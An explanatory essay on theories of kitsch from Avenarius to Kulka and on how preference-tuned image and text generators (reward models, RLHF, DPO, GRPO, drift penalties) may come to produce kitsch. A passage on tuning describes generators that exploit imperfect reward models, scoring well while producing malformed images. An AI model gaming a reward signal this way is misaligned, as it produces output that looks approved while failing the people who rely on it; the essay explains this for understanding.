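# Theories of kitsch and AI generators trained for broad approval

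## What is kitsch, and how is a generator trained on approval?

Kitsch is work made for immediate and wide appeal, usually through familiar feelings and conventional form. Garden gnomes, Eiffel Tower fridge magnets and porcelain puppies are typical examples. The word is mostly an insult. It is about 150 years old, and critics were debating what kitsch is and what it lacks long before computers could generate images or text. Developers now tune image and text generators on scores that predict how much people will like each output. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that kitsch is an almost necessary result of how developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text.

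### A Munich insult

*A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019) traces the word "kitsch" to Munich in the late 1860s, where artists and art dealers used it for cheap artistic goods. Nobody knows for certain where they got it. Lisa Schmalzried, introducing the kitsch issue of the aesthetics journal ESPES (2024), gives three competing explanations. Munich artists may have garbled the English word "sketch" while selling quick landscapes to tourists, or the word may come from the *Kitsche*, a tool for scraping mud and excrement off the street, or from *verkitschen*, a Swabian verb for sly petty trading. Schmalzried notes that each explanation contains something unflattering.

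The "sketch" story comes from Ferdinand Avenarius, who edited a magazine devoted to good taste. In *Oskar Schlemmer's Kitsch (1922)*, Brayshaw (2021) translates a 1920 remark by Avenarius that artists call a picture kitsch if it appeals broadly to popular taste and sells easily. This definition depends only on the audience and the market, not on skill or subject. The Stuttgart art historian Gustav Pazaurek cared more about the objects, and thought kitsch had to be as cheap as possible while looking precious. His 1912 book on good and bad taste pictures a porcelain beer mug in the shape of Bismarck's head. Pazaurek had founded a Museum of Kitsch in 1909 to warn people off such things, but it became a popular attraction.

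People soon applied the word well beyond pictures. Kjellman-Chapin (2013), in *Kitsch*, finds scholars using it in fields as distant as urban planning and religious studies, and Schmalzried's list of possible kitsch includes sermons, political speeches, declarations of love and perhaps an Alpine lake. Since the 1960s many writers have defended kitsch, and some accuse its older critics of arrogance or sexism. No definition is generally accepted, which Grba (2025), in *Bizarre Love Triangle*, connects with the lack of an agreed definition of art. Most definitions include wide and easy appeal, and some philosophers, Tomáš Kulka above all, add stricter conditions on subject and form.

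### Bad art, camp and slop

Kitsch often shows great technical skill, and bad art can fail as kitsch. A botched portrait that nobody can recognise, for example, pleases no one. In *The Antinomy of Kitsch*, Schmalzried (2024) therefore defines kitsch by its dominant function, which is to let a large group of people enjoy themselves through their own emotions. Schmalzried also separates kitsch, the category, from being kitschy, a property that real art can have. Someone can therefore find Gustav Klimt's painting *The Kiss* kitschy without doubting that it is art. A researcher who asks readers which of two stories is kitschier is asking about the property, so the answers don't establish whether either story is literature.

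Sontag's *Notes on "Camp"* (1964) describes camp as a sensibility, a love of artifice and exaggeration that only initiates share. Many camp favourites are kitsch or bad art, but not all are, and not all kitsch is camp. Sontag excludes the novel *Peyton Place*, for instance, because camp taste draws on the love that went into an object and she finds none there. Because camp is a way of looking, the same lamp may be kitsch to the thousands who bought it because it is pretty and camp to the few who treasure its excess.

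"Slop" is the newest of these words in its present sense and the one most often used against AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces it from old terms for dung and slime, through animal feed, to the internet forums of the 2010s, where posters used it for lazy films before they applied it to AI pictures. Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI (Fortune, *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says*, 2025). Because "low quality" is hard to measure, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions from 19 people with expertise in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy, and broke them down into features that can be counted.

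Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, propose three typical features of slop: a competent surface with little underneath, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. A viewer can see only the competent surface in the work itself. Slop differs from kitsch in the other two features, effort and volume, which concern how the work is made.

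Slop and kitsch do overlap. One AI video, in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white one, has drawn 186.5 million views, and Li and Banks call such material digital kitsch. But when they analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop, the most common complaint was about visible errors, such as bodies that merge two species or an exit sign reading "expror". Users also objected to how many of the videos show cruelty to animals. A maker of kitsch would consider all of these failures, because kitsch needs a subject that people recognise at a glance and feel good about. A garbled picture can therefore be slop without being kitsch. Someone can also spend a week making a flawless piece of kitsch, which would not be slop.

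### Learning to imitate

Developers first train every generator to imitate existing work. They train a text model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To produce text, the model draws a token from its predictions, adds it to the text, and repeats. For pictures, the usual method is to add random noise to training images and train a model to remove it, guided by a caption. Given pure noise and a new caption, the trained model can produce a new picture. A model at this stage, before any tuning on people's preferences, is called a base model.

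*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes in detail how the image company Krea trained its model. The company began with billions of captioned images at low resolution and moved up to larger ones in steps. It kept AI-generated pictures out of this stage because it had found that even a small share of them biases the model's later output.

A base model has not yet been trained to produce what people like, but it already tends towards the usual. Klinge and colleagues observe that next-token training rewards frequent continuations, so the model is unlikely to produce a stylistically odd sentence, even one a reader would have loved.

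Taste can also enter earlier, when developers choose the training pictures. No one can look through billions of images, so developers use an aesthetic predictor, a model that rates how attractive a picture is regardless of what anyone asked for. They typically train it on people's ratings, run it on every image and drop those that score below a cut-off. Lee and colleagues distrust this practice because the predictor may give a photograph a low score for blur that the photographer intended. They still run aesthetic filters on their larger images, but only to remove extremely bad ones, and they do not train the model on high-scoring pictures more often than on others.

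This filtering happens before the generator is trained, so its effects are easy to miss. If the filter removes a kind of picture entirely, that kind will be missing from the base model and every later version. An experimenter who compares the base model with its tuned version would see no change there and might conclude that nobody's taste had narrowed the range of pictures.

### Turning choices into scores

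Developers measure approval by showing raters two outputs for the same prompt and asking which they prefer. Most people find this easier than giving marks out of ten, and their choices are more consistent. The raters need not be members of the public. Krea first ran a large round on automatically generated pairs, then collected human choices entirely from in-house annotators who knew the model's strengths and quirks.

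A few thousand choices cannot cover everything that a generator might produce, so developers train a reward model on them, which supplies a preference score for any new output. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If output A has the score s_A and output B the score s_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

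Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73 raters in 100 picked A over B, A's score settles about 1 above B's. The 27 who preferred B affect only the size of that gap, which is the source of worries about pooling people's preferences.

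### Tuning, and the penalty for drift

Preference tuning is further training that makes highly scored outputs more likely. The reward model that gives the scores only estimates what people prefer, so without safeguards, a generator trained hard enough to raise its scores will produce outputs that score well but look terrible. For example, Lee and colleagues' model produced pictures that were plausible at first glance but had extra fingers and malformed limbs. General-purpose AI judges often missed these errors, so the researchers had to train a separate reward model to catch them.

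The standard safeguard is a drift penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before preference tuning (the base model, usually after a short round of imitation on hand-picked examples). They then train the working copy to maximise, on average,

score − β × log(new probability / old probability)

where the two probabilities are those that the working copy and the frozen copy give to the same output, and β is a number that the developers choose. Take an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the deduction is 0.23. Against a score advantage of 1, that is cheap, and the answer will go on gaining probability. With β at 1 the deduction is 2.3 and the change doesn't pay. So "tuned on preferences" covers a wide range of cases, from a generator that has barely moved to one that has left most of its old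 habits behind.

Three abbreviations recur in this work. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the whole procedure just described, in which a reward model is trained on comparisons and the generator is then tuned by trial and error against its scores. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the generator directly on the pairs, widening the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected outputs relative to the frozen copy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the generator produce several outputs for one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

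Krea used a variant of DPO and then a method in the style of GRPO. Lee and colleagues report a problem with plain DPO that shows how hard drift can be to control. DPO only requires the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected pictures to widen, and their model often widened it by making both less likely, the rejected one faster. If the preferred picture falls from a probability of 1% to 0.8% while the rejected one falls from 1% to 0.2%, the gap has grown as intended, but the lost probability has gone to pictures that no rater compared. Krea's drift eventually produced visible artefacts, and the team altered the method to limit it.

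Generators are also rarely trained for approval alone. In the last stage of training, Krea rewarded the model for following the prompt, rendering text correctly and getting anatomy right, as well as for general attractiveness. The attractiveness score, which came from people's choices between pairs of images, had the most influence.

### Three ways for outputs to be alike

Critics of these systems complain about sameness as often as about sentimentality. Researchers call the growing similarity of outputs homogenization and measure it at three levels that are easy to confuse.

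Suppose someone asks a generator for "a grandmother in a kitchen" a hundred times. If the hundred pictures are nearly the same, that is homogenization within a prompt. If requests for a grandmother, a harbour and a chess game all produce pictures with the same golden light, that is homogenization across prompts, which people tend to call a house style. If generators from five companies all produce much the same old woman for the grandmother request, that is homogenization across models.

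Diversity can change at one level without changing at another. For example, a generator could draw a different kitchen every time and still give every picture it makes the same golden light. Researchers commonly convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its content or style, then average the similarity over many pairs of outputs. The pairs they choose determine which level they measure, so two studies can both report "less diversity" and have found different things.

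### The question

If kitsch results from seeking everyone's approval, there are reasons to expect these systems to make it. Klinge and colleagues call RLHF "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal", which is close to what Avenarius said of pictures in 1920. Lee and colleagues, who build generators, say that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default looks, though they attribute this to a drive for reliability and don't mention kitsch.

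Homogeneity would not show that a generator's output is kitsch, however. A generator that drew only grey cubes would be homogeneous without being kitschy, while another could draw a thousand different puppies that were all kitsch. Nor would kitsch output show that training on approval was the cause. Greeting cards and stock photographs were in the training data before any rater chose between two outputs, so a tuned model's sentimental picture may be the result of imitation. Attributing the sentiment to approval requires comparing the tuned model's output with the base model's on the same prompts.

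## How do critics say that works made for wide appeal are put together?

Avenarius defined kitsch by its audience and its sales, but this doesn't explain how people make works that nearly everyone will like. Between 1933 and 1964, several critics tried to explain it, with romance novels, dance tunes and Soviet painting in mind. Most describe a maker who first decides what response the work should produce, then builds it from materials that have already proved effective. They give different reasons why makers do this and disagree about which works count as kitsch.

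### Doing the viewer's work

The best-known account is *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), in which the American art critic Clement Greenberg imagines a Russian peasant choosing freely between a painting by Picasso and one by Ilya Repin, a nineteenth-century realist whom Soviet officials held up as a model. In the Picasso, lines, colours and spaces stand for a woman. The Repin is a battle scene. The peasant recognises everything in it at once, marvels at how real it looks, follows the story, and prefers it.

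A cultivated viewer also gets recognition, wonder and sympathy from the Picasso, but only by first responding to the shapes and then reflecting on that response. Repin puts the result of that reflection into the picture, so the viewer doesn't have to reflect. In Greenberg's words, he "predigests art for the spectator". More generally, kitsch imitates the effects of art, while the avant-garde (artists who experiment with the means of their art) imitates its processes.

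Repin did not paint the battle scene. Shabanov reports in *Ilya Repin*, a review of a 2019 retrospective, that Greenberg later admitted the mistake. The nearest thing to a battle in Repin's work is a picture of Cossacks writing a rude letter to the Turkish sultan, which Shabanov grants is a good example of predigested storytelling. Other Repins fit the argument less well, such as *They Did Not Expect Him*, which brought the suppressed subject of political prisoners before the Russian public. The mistake doesn't undermine Greenberg's distinction, because somebody painted a battle scene of that kind. But Greenberg clearly hadn't looked closely at Repin's work, and the peasant was imaginary too, so the example illustrates the theory but isn't evidence for it.

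In the 1964 essay "The Structure of Bad Taste", included in *The Open Work*, the Italian philosopher Umberto Eco discusses a common definition of bad taste in art, that the maker prefabricates an effect and imposes it on the audience. His first example is a cemetery statue of Pain, which leaves visitors little room for any mood of their own.

The longer example is a page of German prose about a woman called Brunhilde, who plays the piano at dusk while the sea whispers in the distance. The critic Walther Killy made it by joining six fragments, five by different popular sentimental writers and one by the poet Rilke. Almost nothing happens in the passage except that Brunhilde plays, the wind blows, and by the end angels are singing about the child of Bethlehem.

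Eco, following Killy, observes that the writers chose things that already had poetic associations, such as the wind, the night and the sea, and then didn't trust them to be enough. So the silence is "enchanted", and the wind has "tender" hands that caress a "golden" house. Things whisper, flow, glide and wander until the whole page seems liquid. Poets have used all these words so often that each has lost some of its force, and a writer who wants the old effect has to pile several together. Eco calls the result redundant in the engineering sense, meaning that the same message arrives several times, so a reader can miss half the adjectives and still feel what the writer wanted.

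Killy contrasts this with Goethe, who sometimes broke into verse in the middle of a story to reveal something that the prose could not. The lyrical tone on the Brunhilde page never stops and reveals nothing. Rilke's presence proves less than it seems to, because Killy chose the fragments and removed them from their context.

The Austrian novelist Robert Musil noticed a similar shortcut in silent films, where actors showed anger by rolling their eyes and virtue by being beautiful. McBride's *The Value of Kitsch* (2005) explains that Musil thought kitsch is presented as full of feeling but turns feelings into concepts. A viewer reads the rolling eyes like the word "anger" and learns nothing about what this person's anger is like.

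### Aiming at the beautiful

Musil's compatriot Hermann Broch, also a novelist, thought the fault of kitsch lay in what its maker is trying to do. Broch wrote two essays touching on kitsch in 1933 and returned to it in a lecture to Yale students in 1950. Meeuse, in *Ter inleiding* (1991), finds the year 1933 significant because Broch treats kitsch as a problem for a whole culture, not only for aesthetics.

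Broch (1933) compares the demand "make something beautiful" to telling a talented person to be a genius. He thinks artists do better to aim at good work, which for a novelist means describing a piece of the outer or inner world as it is. Readers of the finished book still find a hero to identify with and a world as people wish or fear it to be, and they call the satisfaction this gives them beautiful. Broch doesn't object to that satisfaction, since every good novel gives it, but a writer of kitsch makes it the main aim and pursues it directly.

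A writer who aims for wide appeal needs recipes. Broch's example is Hedwig Courths-Mahler, a hugely popular German romance novelist who dressed up trivial plots with racehorses and cars. She did not have to describe a car, because the phrase "mighty automobile", used at the right moment, was enough to call up the pleasant association.

In a 1950 lecture, Broch argues that someone who aims at beauty ends up with recipes (Broch, 1950). He compares artists with scientists, who would not get far with only a desire for truth. Scientists have to attend to the object and follow its logic, and if they are lucky they find the truth when they finish. Dürer experimented with perspective and Rembrandt with light in the same spirit, and beauty was the result. Nobody has ever seen beauty in general, only particular beautiful things, so anyone who aims directly at beauty has to aim at kinds of beauty that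 other people have already found. In *Kitsch and Tendentious Art*, Broch adds that the means of producing an effect are always "proven", and that their number can hardly grow, any more than the number of possible dramatic situations can.

Broch calls art an open system and kitsch a closed one. In his view, the goal of art is infinitely far away, and each work can only take a step from where earlier ones stopped. Kitsch puts the goal within reach of any work that follows the rules, as in a game. Broch therefore refuses to call kitsch bad art. He considers it a separate "system of imitation" with its own good and bad examples, and thinks Wagner's work is the best kitsch so far.

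Broch's most persuasive example is Joseph von Eichendorff's eight-line poem "Abendlandschaft" ("Evening Landscape"). In the first six lines, a shepherd plays a tune, a shot sounds far away, woods and streams murmur, and the last light plays behind a hill. Broch ranks these lines among the finest in German. In the last two, the speaker longs for wings to fly into the sunset, and Broch hears an empty imitation of folk song. Many readers will hear the drop in quality too. But the example doesn't fit the theory very well, because Broch's explanation is that Romantic poets could not keep up the tension, which is a failure of strength rather than a change of aim.

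Broch's argument resembles Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Broch could not have made the comparison himself, because he died in 1951 and the economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in 1975. The comparison works well up to a point. Readers' pleasure is a fair sign of good work as long as novelists are aiming at good work. Once novelists aim at the pleasure itself, they find easier ways to produce it, such as the mighty automobile, and it no longer indicates that the work is good.

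The two ideas differ on whether people can aim at the real goal. An exam mark stands in for knowledge, but a teacher can ignore the mark and teach the subject. Broch thinks that beauty is the goal of art but that artists can't aim at it. They can aim at things people have already found beautiful, which stand in for beauty as the exam mark stands in for knowledge.

### Standard parts and borrowed parts

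Courths-Mahler had to apply the recipes herself. The German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who spent the war years in the United States, studied an industry that had turned recipes into a production method. In *On Popular Music* (1941), Adorno and Simpson call standardization the fundamental characteristic of popular songs. The chorus has thirty-two bars, and the tune stays within an octave and one note. The subjects are also standard, including mother songs, home songs, nonsense songs and laments for a lost girl. Each part begins and ends with standard harmonies, whatever happens in between.

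Listeners want to keep hearing what they know, but they would soon tire of identical songs, so each one needs something to mark it out. Adorno used the term pseudo-individualization for surface variety that hides a standard structure. Examples include a catch in the singer's voice or a trumpet solo that sounds improvised. Beckett, explaining Adorno in *New Left Review*, points out that songwriters are open about using the thirty-two-bar form but hide the fact that the details are standard too.

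Beckett's summary also suggests that we can tell a gimmick from real individuality by whether the detail develops. Suppose a song has one strange chord in its fifth bar. The chord is a gimmick if the tune then returns to the expected harmony, since a listener who missed it could still predict the rest. If it is more than a gimmick, it changes what comes next so much that the same listener couldn't follow the music.

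In *The Culture Industry* (1944), Horkheimer and Adorno extend the charge to films, radio and magazines, which they describe as a single uniform system. They open by attacking the theory that culture fell into chaos when religion lost its hold, and Broch held a similar view. McBride explains that he thought Western values had split since the Renaissance into separate systems for business, war and art, and that kitsch dominates periods when values are divided in this way. Horkheimer and Adorno argue instead that culture now makes everything alike. The two positions are easier to combine than their tone suggests, because people who no longer share a faith can still buy the same songs.

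Popular songs share parts with one another, whereas kitsch, in Eco's account, takes its parts from art. Eco calls a recognisable element of an artist's style a "styleme". He defines kitsch as a styleme taken from its original work and put into a new one that cannot absorb it, with the result presented as fresh.

Eco's main example is Giovanni Boldini's society portraits. Boldini painted women's faces and shoulders in smooth, inviting detail because his clients wanted to look desirable. From the neckline down, he painted the dresses and backgrounds in loose Impressionist strokes. Eco finds no formal reason for the change. In his view, Boldini used the loose strokes to reassure everyone that they were looking at art, so they could enjoy the faces and shoulders without guilt.

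Eco also compares two Italian sentences. In *The Betrothed*, Alessandro Manzoni spends pages on how a family forced a girl named Gertrude to become a nun. A man then speaks to her from a window, and Manzoni writes only that the poor wretch answered. The reader has to work out what the answer will cost her. Edmondo De Amicis ends a scene in the children's book *Cuore* with a sentence of nearly the same form. A schoolboy's bedraggled mother has sobbed out her troubles to the headmaster, who cries that the boy is killing her, "And that rascal smiled." By this point De Amicis has left the reader nothing to work out. (By Eco's definition Killy's Brunhilde page is kitsch however good Rilke's original was, since Killy cut the pieces out of their contexts and sewed them into one that can't support them.)

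The American critic Dwight Macdonald had drawn a related distinction in "Masscult and Midcult" (1960), which Eco quotes at length. Masscult is mass entertainment that ignores high culture. Midcult has the same formulas and built-in reactions but covers them with what Macdonald calls "a cultural figleaf".

Macdonald's best evidence is a comparison of two works by Hemingway, the 1920s story "The Undefeated" and the later book *The Old Man and the Sea*. Both are about an old-timer who gets one last chance. In the story, a bullfighter knocks on a manager's door, hears nothing, and feels that someone is inside. In the book, the fisherman's patched sail looks like "the flag of permanent defeat". Macdonald complains about the book's mock-biblical "ands", its generic characters called only "the old man" and "the boy", and its hero, who says he is strange instead of proving it. The story is 57 pages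 long and the book 140, yet Macdonald finds that more happens in the story. This is a fairer test than Greenberg's because the two works share an author and a theme and differ only in style.

Eco draws five conditions for midcult from this analysis. The maker borrows the methods of the avant-garde after others have worn them out, builds the work to produce effects, sells it as art, and leaves buyers feeling that they have experienced culture. Macdonald's other examples often meet only one or two of these conditions. They include a Bible in modern English, whose readers wanted to understand it, and household goods based on designs from the Bauhaus, a German school whose designers had wanted everyone to have such goods. Eco suspects that Macdonald is really annoyed by popularity, which amounts to a charge of snobbery.

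### Market, maker or form

These critics give different causes for the same features. Adorno blames the market. In the *Kenyon Review*, he argues that composers lost their feudal protectors in the late eighteenth century and had to sell their music. After that, they wrote either to sell or in violent reaction against the market. Greenberg's account started from a similar position. In *Clement Greenberg's Theory of Art* (1982), T. J. Clark says that Greenberg's idea of what counts as an explanation was originally Marxist.

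Broch saw that capitalists could hardly be responsible for the kitsch flourishing in Soviet Russia. In *Partisan Review* (1939), Macdonald argued that Russians crowded into the Tretyakov museum to see Repin's paintings because the state had conditioned them to shun "formalism". Greenberg disagreed. He thought that people love kitsch in every modern country, and that dictators supply it because it is popular and carries propaganda well. If the masses asked for avant-garde art, Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin would soon try to provide it. Mussolini had favoured the Futurists and built modernist railway stations for years, but he abandoned modernist art when he realised that it was more useful to please the public than its masters.

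Greenberg's evidence shows at most that rulers follow popular taste, not where that taste comes from. Binkley, in *O Kitsch como um Sistema Repetitivo*, suggests that modern life has undermined people's sense of security and that the repetition in kitsch responds to this, which could happen without a market or a dictator. The Soviet case rules out capitalism as a necessary cause, but it is consistent with a weaker version of the market theory, in which anyone who has to please a very large number of people, whether a record company or a ministry of culture, has a reason to use what has already pleased them.

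If the maker's aim causes kitsch, as Broch thinks, "aim" has to mean whatever the maker's choices actually serve, whether or not the maker knows it. It can't mean a conscious aim to deceive. Eco says that De Amicis may have produced kitsch by accident, and Broch is sure that Courths-Mahler, if asked what happens in her novels, would say they show the world as it really is, or at least as it should be. A definition that required conscious intention might also exclude generators from the start.

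Eco thinks that whether a work is kitsch depends on how it is presented as well as how it is made. He admires Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*, but thinks it becomes kitsch when a conductor in tails performs it for a classical audience, even if the notes are the same. Emilio Salgari's pirate novels are the opposite case. The heroine has eyes as blue as the sea and hair like a rain of gold, and the hero shivers to the bottom of his soul. Eco finds every device for instant effect in these novels, but doesn't call them kitsch because Salgari never pretended to be producing art.

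Eco and Adorno disagree about dance music. Adorno treats a dance tune built on the standard pattern as a model of what is wrong with popular music. Eco says that Gershwin's dance music can never be kitsch, because Gershwin wrote it for dancing and it serves that purpose perfectly. But Eco's rule also excludes porcelain knick-knacks from kitsch, since he classes them with Salgari's novels as goods that nobody sells as art. His definition is therefore far from what most people mean by the word.

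### Are the definitions circular?

A definition of kitsch is circular if a critic must already know which works are kitsch to apply it. Greenberg comes close to this when he says that Repin offers a way round what is "necessarily difficult in genuine art". If genuine art must be difficult, easy pictures are excluded by definition, and his example of the peasant looking at pictures adds no evidence. His claim about predigestion is more useful. A critic can assess how much a viewer has to supply before a picture makes sense or moves them, whether or not the picture is good.

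Broch's theory faces a harder problem because it depends on telling good work from work that is merely beautiful. McBride asks whether artistic value exists independently of the discussions in which critics separate art from kitsch, or whether those discussions create it. Broch believed that it exists independently, in a realm of ideas outside experience. Someone who doesn't believe in such a realm will suspect that "good work" means the work Broch admired. Musil was more cautious and asked only whether a work replaces a particular experience with a ready-made formula.

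Adorno and Simpson write that popular music is standardized "even where the attempt is made to circumvent standardization". If every departure from the pattern counts as pseudo-individualization, no song could be evidence against their claim. They can avoid this problem by asking whether a detail develops, but some hit songs might pass that test. Macdonald's account is most circular where he uses a work's popularity both as his complaint about it and as proof that the complaint is right.

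Eco's formula also depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide that a borrowed element doesn't fit. But Eco argues each case from the work itself, so anyone who thinks Boldini had a good reason to change style at the neckline can dispute Eco's judgement by giving that reason.

### Art that was made to please

Eco also raises a historical objection to all of this. According to Aristotle, the function of tragedy and music in Greece was to produce a psychological effect. In many societies people have judged art by how well it amused them, aroused them or moved them to worship. People became suspicious of an immediate effect only where they had come to think of art as made for its own sake. Eco shows that popular prints were already sold by emotional appeal in the sixteenth century.

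This problem is most serious for Greenberg. He calls the Romantic poets "the original sinners whose guilt kitsch inherited" because, he says, Keats wrote mainly about the effect of poetry on himself. If makers of kitsch learned from Keats, Greenberg needs a criterion other than effects to distinguish Keats's poetry from kitsch.

Broch never claimed that art could do without effects. He says that theatre and opera depend on them, and that no art can manage without a drop of kitsch. He objects to works whose main purpose is the effect. This is a better reply than saying that older artists had to please only a patron and that trouble starts when an artist has to please everybody. That answer may work for court composers, but Greek tragedians competed before audiences of thousands.

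One way to find the difference is to ask what remains in a work after it has produced its effect. Eco mentions people who read *The Betrothed* only to find out what happens to its young lovers, Renzo and Lucia. They get that effect, and they can still find the sentence about Gertrude if they reread the book.

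## What makes a work kitsch, and is its sentiment a fault?

Readers can go back to the sentence about Gertrude because Manzoni gives them something they did not already have. In *Kitsch and Art* (1996), the Czech philosopher Tomáš Kulka defines kitsch partly by its failure to give its audience anything new in this way. His definition is still the usual starting point, and Klinge and colleagues use it in their argument about LLMs.

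### Three conditions

According to Kulka, a work is kitsch if it meets these conditions:

1. It "depicts objects or themes that are highly charged with stock emotions".
2. Those objects or themes are "instantly and effortlessly identifiable".
3. It "does not substantially enrich our associations relating to the depicted objects or themes".

A stock emotion is a feeling that nearly everyone readily has about a given subject, such as tenderness towards small children. Each of the three conditions is necessary for kitsch, and together they are sufficient. *Umění a kýč* (Kulka, 2014), the expanded Czech edition, adds that all three come in degrees, so one picture can be a clearer case of kitsch than another. It also allows for kitsch about subjects that people simply find beautiful, such as horses.

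Kulka imagines a skilled painter who has never seen kitsch, has to produce some, and asks for advice. If the painter chooses a crying child, the child should be cute and weep quietly, because hysterical screaming would upset people instead of moving them. An ordinary chair would not work as a subject, however badly painted, because people have no ready emotional response to chairs.

Viewers also have to recognize the crying child at once, so the painter needs skill and a style they already know. A kitten painted with 27 legs, in the manner of Duchamp's *Nude Descending a Staircase*, would be unlikely to sell. But the familiar style need not be accurate. The children in these pictures have eyes too big for their faces, and Kulka estimates that most of their tears are three to five times life size.

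Finally, the painter should leave out whatever would make this a particular child. As a rough check, Kulka suggests replacing the picture with a label reading "crying child" and asking whether the label calls up much the same associations. If it does, the picture has added nothing. Manet's *A Bar at the Folies-Bergère* also has an appealing, easily recognised subject, a pretty barmaid, but the label "barmaid" would be a poor substitute for the painting. After looking at the painting, people may find real bars more beautiful.

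The same conditions apply to poems. Klinge and colleagues print an AI-written poem in the style of Lord Byron, about a beautiful woman with a broken heart. Unrequited love is a stock emotion, and the subject is obvious from the first verse or two. Comparing the poem with Byron's "She Walks in Beauty", which it echoes, helps show whether it enriches anything. Byron likens the woman to a cloudless night, where most poets would have chosen daylight, and describes her looks as a meeting of dark and bright. A reader may come away thinking of darkness as a part of beauty. The AI poem has "eyes that shine like stars above", an image most readers could have thought of themselves.

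The definition needs the condition about stock emotions because traffic signs would meet the other two. A level-crossing sign is instantly recognisable and conventional, and it doesn't enrich anyone's idea of a level crossing. The psychologist Ortlieb points out in *In the Mood for Kitsch?* (2024) that emotional content separates kitsch from such signs.

### Would it matter if the details changed?

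Kulka's explanation of what is wrong with kitsch depends on a distinction between aesthetic and artistic value. Aesthetic value lies in what a viewer can see in the work, such as how well the parts fit together. Artistic value is the importance of the work's innovations for other art, and judging it requires knowing some history. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* (1907) has enormous artistic value, but some critics who consider it fundamental to modern art also find the drawing hasty, the colours clashing and the composition confused. When Picasso first showed it to people, the critic Félix Fénéon advised him to stick to caricature.

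In Kulka's view, kitsch has no artistic value because its makers only use conventions that other people established. But seventeenth-century Dutch still lifes also brought little that was new, and people admire them for their technique. So Kulka has to show that kitsch lacks aesthetic value as well, which is awkward because a typical kitten picture is neatly composed and its colours don't clash, and on those grounds it is better than the Picasso.

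His way out is to ask what would happen if someone altered the details. Take all the changes that would leave a work recognisably the same work. Let a be the number that would make it worse, b the number that would make it better, and c the number that would make no difference. Then

aesthetic value = (a − b) × (a + b + c) × (a + b) / (c + 1)

The term a − b stands for unity, because a well-made work is easy to spoil and hard to improve. The total a + b + c stands for complexity, since an intricate work offers more things to change. The fraction stands for intensity, which is high when most details matter.

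Kulka doesn't expect anyone to count changes, but invented numbers show how the formula behaves. If each work has 100 possible changes, a fine painting that 70 would spoil and 10 would improve scores about 22,900. A poor painting that 20 would spoil and 60 would improve scores about −15,200. Few changes would make the picture of the crying child better or worse. The child could sit or stand, wear different clothes, or be a girl instead of a boy. If 3 changes would spoil the picture, 2 would improve it and 95 would make no difference, it scores about 5.

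The picture of a crying child therefore scores higher than the poor painting. This result is close to Kulka's point, and to Broch's view that kitsch is a separate system rather than bad art, even though it looks like a mistake in the formula. A critic can explain what a bad painter failed at and how to fix it, but critics rarely suggest improvements to a picture of a crying child.

Poetry seemed to be a problem for this theory, because every word in a poem is supposed to count. Neta DeLeonová, a student at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, objected that Kulka's theory made kitsch poems impossible. Kulka conceded that he should have discussed them, and replied with an experiment on "Vzhůru prapory!" ("Up with the Banners!"), a Czech Catholic marching poem that Karel Dostál-Lutinov published in 1913. The poem sets God against the devil and urges everyone to march. Kulka shuffled its lines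 between the stanzas and called the result "Prapory vzhůru!" ("Banners Up!"). The new version still rhymes and works as a marching poem, and Kulka leaves readers to decide whether it is any worse.

I'd trust the shuffled poem more than the formula.

The formula's rule about which changes count is weak. Kulka admits that a splash of paint across the kitten's face would ruin the picture, but he excludes this change because the result would no longer be the same piece of kitsch. If every change that matters produces a different work, only harmless changes are left to count. He also assumes that people who like these pictures wouldn't care about the details. They might have firm views on the colour of the child's jumper, and showing them versions with different colours would test this.

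### Cushions, Madonnas and Renoir

An abstract pattern depicts nothing, so by Kulka's definition it can hardly be kitsch, yet many people would call a gilded, sequinned cushion kitsch. The art historian Martina Pachmanová raised a similar objection about pictures that imitate Jackson Pollock's drip paintings and rely on his reputation. Kulka replies that such a picture is derivative, which is a different fault, and that it won't move anyone to tears. He more readily accepts that Surrealist pictures can be kitsch, such as the views of a twisted Prague Castle with a big-eared Kafka peering out, which sell very well on Charles Bridge.

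He would probably call the cushion bad taste, a wider category than kitsch. One of his borderline cases is a coffee service covered in Kafka's handwriting, priced at 23,000 crowns. He suggests it may be bad taste if the owners drink from it and kitsch if they keep it in a display cabinet. The distinction is reasonable, but it means his definition fits sentimental pictures better than the full range of things people call kitsch.

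Religious images are harder to classify under Kulka's definition. He concedes that some routine Florentine paintings of the Virgin Mary seem to meet all three conditions, and that anyone who painted them today would be making Christian kitsch. He exempts the originals because they helped establish a new style. But then nobody can tell from the picture alone whether it is kitsch, and the definition must also include when it was painted.

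Orthodox icons raise a different problem. Kulka complains that people look through kitsch to its subject, so that the picture merely stands in for the thing it shows. He takes this idea of a transparent picture from the English philosopher Roger Scruton. But an icon painter follows an approved model, and worshippers are supposed to look through the image to the saint. The icon is therefore meant to have the transparency that Kulka considers a defect in the kitten picture.

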